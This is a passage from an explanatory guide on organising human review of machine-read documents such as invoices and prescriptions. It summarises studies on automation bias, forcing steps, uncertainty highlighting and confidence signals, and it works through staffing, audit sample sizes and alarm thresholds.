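An organisation controls most of the conditions that affect whether its reviewers catch errors, including what appears on their screens, when they see the machine's answer and how many cases they have to finish in a day. Researchers have tested several of these choices. Each remedy needs to be checked for its effect on cases the machine read correctly as well as those it misread.

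### What the reviewer sees

A reviewer who sees only the machine's reading can judge only whether it is plausible. That may be enough to catch a prescription misread as daily methotrexate, but it won't reveal that an invoice total of 1,240.00 should have been 1,488.00, because both amounts look normal. If the reviewer also sees the source text, they can compare the two. Reviewers who see only the source have to interpret it themselves, which takes longer but keeps the machine's mistake from influencing them.

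Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the second option on a task very similar to checking invoices. They showed 2,784 people tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that supposedly came from an AI, and asked whether each figure was right. The researchers had written the figures themselves, imitating mistakes that language models make with such tables.

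| Error in the figure | Share of people who caught it |
|---|---|
| A misspelled number, such as one with two digits confused | 82% |
| A number from the wrong year or category | 77% |
| A number that broke the rules on what to count | 31% |

A net amount in the total field is an error of the second kind, so clerks who did as well as these participants would catch it about three times in four. That is much better than in most of the automation bias experiments, probably because the answer was on the same screen. But four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong, a far higher share than a clerk would normally see. The last row is more worrying, because most people accepted a figure that broke the rules even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

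For deferred cases, the office must also decide whether to show reviewers the machine's best guess and whether to tell them that its confidence was low. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested both choices on 198 people, using 80 photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. An AI's confidence had been too low to decide whether each photograph contained an animal. People were right 61.9% of the time when told only that the AI had deferred, and 58.4% when told nothing. Showing the AI's guess lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8% on average.

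Showing the guess lowered accuracy overall because people and the AI had trouble with the same photographs. When the AI was right, most people would have agreed with it anyway, so seeing only its guess raised their accuracy by just 5.1 points. When it was wrong, people did no better than chance without the guess, and seeing it lowered their accuracy by a further 8.7 points. The study used photographs chosen so that the AI was right on half of them. On these figures, showing the guess would help overall if the AI were right on more than about 63% of the deferred cases.

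Bondi and colleagues doubt that the same pattern would hold for other data or for experts. They suspect the deferral message worked because people concentrated harder on photographs they thought were difficult. Reviewers who see only deferred cases would learn nothing new from that message, but a specific reason, such as "no dose found", would still help them know where to look.

### Answering before the machine does

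A forcing step makes people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, had 199 people look at pictures of meals and pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, so they could replace it. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

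| | Right when the AI was wrong | Right over all questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| Suggestion after a forcing step | 27% | 57% |

With the forcing steps, people were right more than three times as often when the AI was wrong, though people with no AI still did much better on those questions. Overall scores rose by only one point. The 19-point gain on the quarter of questions the AI got wrong should have raised them by nearly five, so people probably ignored more of its correct suggestions as well. Participants also found the versions with forcing steps more complex to use. When they also had to choose the best replacement, only those who enjoy demanding mental work did significantly better with a forcing step.

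Reviewers who commit to an answer before seeing a model's may still give it up. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then again with a language model's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but they kept a correct answer only 64.6% of the time when the model was wrong, and switched from a wrong answer 64.3% of the time when the model was right.

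Switching at those rates could do damage on deferred cases, where the machine is wrong more often. Suppose that on the 200 deferred readings in the worked example, the machine's guess is right 70% of the time and the clerk is right 95% of the time, with independent errors. The clerk gets ten wrong, and the machine is right on seven of those. The machine is wrong on 57 that the clerk got right. If the clerk then saw the machine's guesses and switched as often as the physicians did, they would correct four or five errors and make about 20 new ones.

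Clerks with the document in front of them should be harder to mislead, but the program doesn't have to show them its guess. It can flag only that its reading differs from the clerk's and prompt the clerk to look again. This would happen in about 65 of the 200 cases and could expose up to seven errors. If a smudge caused the clerk and the program to misread the text in the same way, their readings would agree and nobody would look again.

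Small differences in effort also affect which errors reviewers catch. Half of Beck and colleagues' participants had to type the correct figure whenever they rejected one, and they rejected fewer figures than the other half. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, compared with 66%). An office that cares most about missed errors could let clerks reject a value with one click and have someone else supply the right one. It could also require clerks to click where the value appears in the document before accepting it, so that accepting takes about as much work as rejecting.

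Paying reviewers for accuracy may not help. Beck and colleagues offered some participants a bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth, and it made no clear difference. Attitudes mattered more. People who had expressed scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. This doesn't show that telling staff to be sceptical would have the same effect.

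### A traffic light for medical advice

The team that ran the Pakistani trial of flawed ChatGPT advice has since tested a remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six written cases, along with ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations that they could choose to consult. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the recommendations. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a numerical rating and coloured signal for each recommendation.

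The signal came from three language models, each of which rated its confidence in the recommendation. According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, red meant that their average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange meant that it was above that level but below 100%, and green meant that all three models were completely confident.

The doctors given this nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be slight or nearly twice the estimate. The score covered the whole diagnostic process, from the list of possible diagnoses to the next steps. The doctors saw the accuracy figure and the coloured signal together, so the study can't separate their effects.

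The nudge probably left much of the harm from the flawed recommendations uncorrected. In the earlier trial, errors in three of the six recommendations lowered doctors' performance by about 14 points. If the errors in the new trial did as much damage, the nudge undid roughly half of it. The comparison is rough because the two trials used different models and designs. Everyone in the new trial received the three flawed recommendations, so the trial did not measure how far the nudged doctors fell short of doctors with sound advice.

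A signal like this also misses any error that all three models share, and one of the three was GPT-5.1 itself. The models can probably spot planted errors more easily than the mistakes ChatGPT makes on its own. A larger share of errors might therefore get a green light in ordinary use, which could make a doctor more confident in them.

### Highlights and links

Highlighting uncertain words is meant to direct readers to the risky parts of a text. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested this on 192 people who answered difficult medical questions with help from a language model. Half of the model's answers were wrong. When the interface shaded uncertain words in red, people agreed with the model 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% without shading. Agreement rose by about six points for both right and wrong answers, and accuracy didn't improve.

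Other participants saw a diagram with a confidence score for each step of the model's reasoning. They agreed with the model no more often than people without the diagram, but they opened the source links on fewer questions (31.8%, compared with 55.7%) and did fewer web searches.

*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring the uncertainty of individual passages, warns that readers may assume somebody has checked the unmarked text. It adds that confident errors, which a model repeats every time, get the lowest uncertainty scores. These errors would therefore be in the text readers are most likely to skip. Villavicencio and colleagues recorded people's clicks but not which words they read, so their results fit this explanation without proving it.

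Highlighting had a different effect when people answered first. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people questions from the US law school admission test, then showed them a language model's advice and let them answer again. Those who saw uncertain words highlighted resisted more of the wrong advice. They also seemed to follow less of the right advice, though that difference could be due to chance. A plain reminder to verify the information did better. It improved people's responses to both right and wrong advice, but not when they estimated the number of beans in a jar.

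Highlights can also show which facts an answer depends on. *HoT* (2025) describes a test in which 63 students had up to two minutes to decide whether a language model had answered a question correctly. Some saw coloured highlights linking the model's reasoning to facts in the question.

| | With highlights | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Recognised a right answer as right | 84% | 79% |
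| Recognised a wrong answer as wrong | 55% | 72% |

Suppose reviewers with these rates check 1,000 readings, ten of which are wrong. The highlights would save about four hours and prevent about 56 needless rejections, but the reviewers would catch five or six of the errors instead of seven. That might be a good trade for minor invoice fields and a very bad one for drug doses.

Links to the source seem more promising. In *Traceable Text* (2024), phrases in an AI summary of a patient's record linked to the passages they came from. Readers with links answered questions about the record faster, and were right much more often when the summary contained something false. But having a question to answer gave them a reason to follow the links, and a reviewer who only has to sign the summary may not follow them.

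Reviewers seem to catch more errors when they are given new information. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), adding relevant outside information helped raters tell right answers from wrong ones, but rewording a model's justification or making its stated confidence more accurate didn't. Most of the raters were language models standing in for people, with a small human study as a check. For a prescription, the outside information might be the drug's usual dose and frequency, printed next to the directions.

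### How many reviewers does this take?

Suppose an office receives 10,000 documents a day and defers 15% of them to human reviewers. At three minutes each, reviewing those 1,500 documents takes 75 hours a day. If one person can manage six hours of careful reading a day, the office needs 13 reviewers, before allowing for illness or holidays. Each further percentage point of deferral adds five hours. A forced 30-second wait on each deferred document would add 12.5 hours, or two more reviewers, and having two people read each one independently would double the review hours.

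If the office has only eight reviewers, they can give the full three minutes to 960 of the day's 1,500 documents. The office could leave the other 540 waiting, which would add 540 to the queue every day. It could have the reviewers hurry through all 1,500 in just under two minutes each, or it could lower its threshold and let the program act on the 540 that scored highest.

The choice between the last two depends on how much worse reviewers get when they hurry. Suppose that they get 5% of documents wrong at three minutes each, and that the program would get 10% of those 540 documents wrong. Lowering the threshold then leads to about 102 errors a day, 48 by people and 54 by the program. Hurrying leads to fewer errors only if the reviewers' error rate stays below 6.8%. Hurrying is also harder to notice, because a two-minute review looks the same in the records as a three-minute one.

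Prescribers get more drug-safety alerts than they can use. They often override them, and many of those overrides are justified. If five alerts in 100 concern a real danger, someone who dismisses all of them without reading is right 95 times. Bo and colleagues use the term "alarm fatigue" for the way people learn to ignore warnings that keep proving unfounded, and they suggest showing warnings only when errors are particularly likely. Accurate alerts are still useful, since students in Lyell and colleagues' study missed far fewer dangerous prescriptions with them than with no alerts.

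Clerks who review deferred readings may start approving the program's guesses on sight if they find that 19 in every 20 are right, particularly when they are behind. The office should therefore track what share of these readings the clerks change. A very low share means either that the program defers too much or that the clerks have stopped checking.

An office can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting wrong readings in the queue, counting how many the reviewers accept, and removing them before anyone pays an invoice or fills a prescription. If reviewers catch 12 of 20, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%, so a useful estimate requires 100 or more planted errors. These should also resemble the errors the program actually makes. With results like Beck and colleagues', an office that planted only misspelled numbers would conclude that its reviewers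 catch 82% of errors, when they might catch only 31% of those that require knowing the rules.

### Finding the silent errors

To find errors the system did not flag, somebody has to check a random sample of the readings it accepted. If 1% of those readings were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). An office that finds no errors in 300 can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%, it needs 3,000 readings without an error. Dividing three by the number checked gives the approximate limit in each case.

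If reviewers find one error in 300 readings, they can conclude only that the error rate is below about 1.6%. To bring that limit back down to 1%, the office would have to check about 475 readings and find no more than one error. The number of readings checked matters far more than their share of the total. The Home Office checked perhaps 0.3% of its asylum summaries, but if it chose those 203 at random, they were enough to show a failure rate far above 1%.

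In the office with 10,000 documents a day, 8,500 go through without review. An error rate of 1% would mean 85 wrong documents a day, and 0.1% would mean eight or nine. At three minutes each, checking 300 documents takes 15 hours and checking 3,000 takes 150, which is two days' work for the whole review team. The office could spread the larger check over a month, but would then need a month to find out whether it was meeting the 0.1% limit.

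These limits assume that auditors catch every error in the sample. If they see the program's reading and catch only 77% of its errors, as Beck and colleagues' participants did with numbers taken from the wrong place, finding no errors in 300 readings supports an error rate below about 1.3%. If they catch only 31%, the limit rises to about 3.2%. Auditors should therefore read the source without seeing the program's answer, and software can compare the two. The readings should also come from different documents, because errors cluster within documents.

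An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate in one field or for one group of people. Suppose that 5% of a benefit office's letters are handwritten, mostly by older claimants. A sample of 300 letters would include about 15 handwritten ones, and finding no errors in those 15 would only support the conclusion that their error rate is below about 18%. The office would need to check about 300 handwritten letters to draw as strong a conclusion about them as about the rest. Each field also needs a sample of about that size, although checking one field takes less time than checking a whole document. This is a lot of work for a small office, which might have to start with the fields and groups where an error would do the most harm.

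### When the sample gets worse

The office should decide in advance which result would make it stop relying on the program, because people can always find a reason to wait for one more sample. Suppose 0.5% of accepted readings are normally wrong and the office checks 300 a week, so it expects to find one or two errors. If it sends the work back to people whenever it finds five or more in a week, it will have a false alarm about once a year. It will detect a rise in the error rate to 3% within a week about 95% of the time, but a rise to 2% only about 70% of the time.

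Sending all 10,000 documents back to people would take 500 hours of reading a day, and the office has staff for only 75 hours, so it needs a narrower rule for most failures. If the errors all come from a new invoice layout that makes up 5% of documents, sending every invoice with that layout to people adds about 21 hours a day. The Bureau of Labor Statistics similarly sent every injury report that mentioned covid to a person. For a wider failure, the office would need a plan for which documents can wait and where to find more reviewers.

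Tracking fields separately also produces more false alarms. With ten fields and a 2% weekly chance of a false alarm in each, at least one field would trigger the rule about one week in six. That is tolerable if the rule sends only that field back to people, and they can switch the program back on once a fresh sample has few enough errors.

The office also has to deal with the readings it accepted before the alarm. If the last good sample was five working days ago, the program has since acted on 42,500 documents. Reviewers can't reread them all, so they should start with those where a mistake would do the most harm and could still be undone, such as payments that haven't left the bank.
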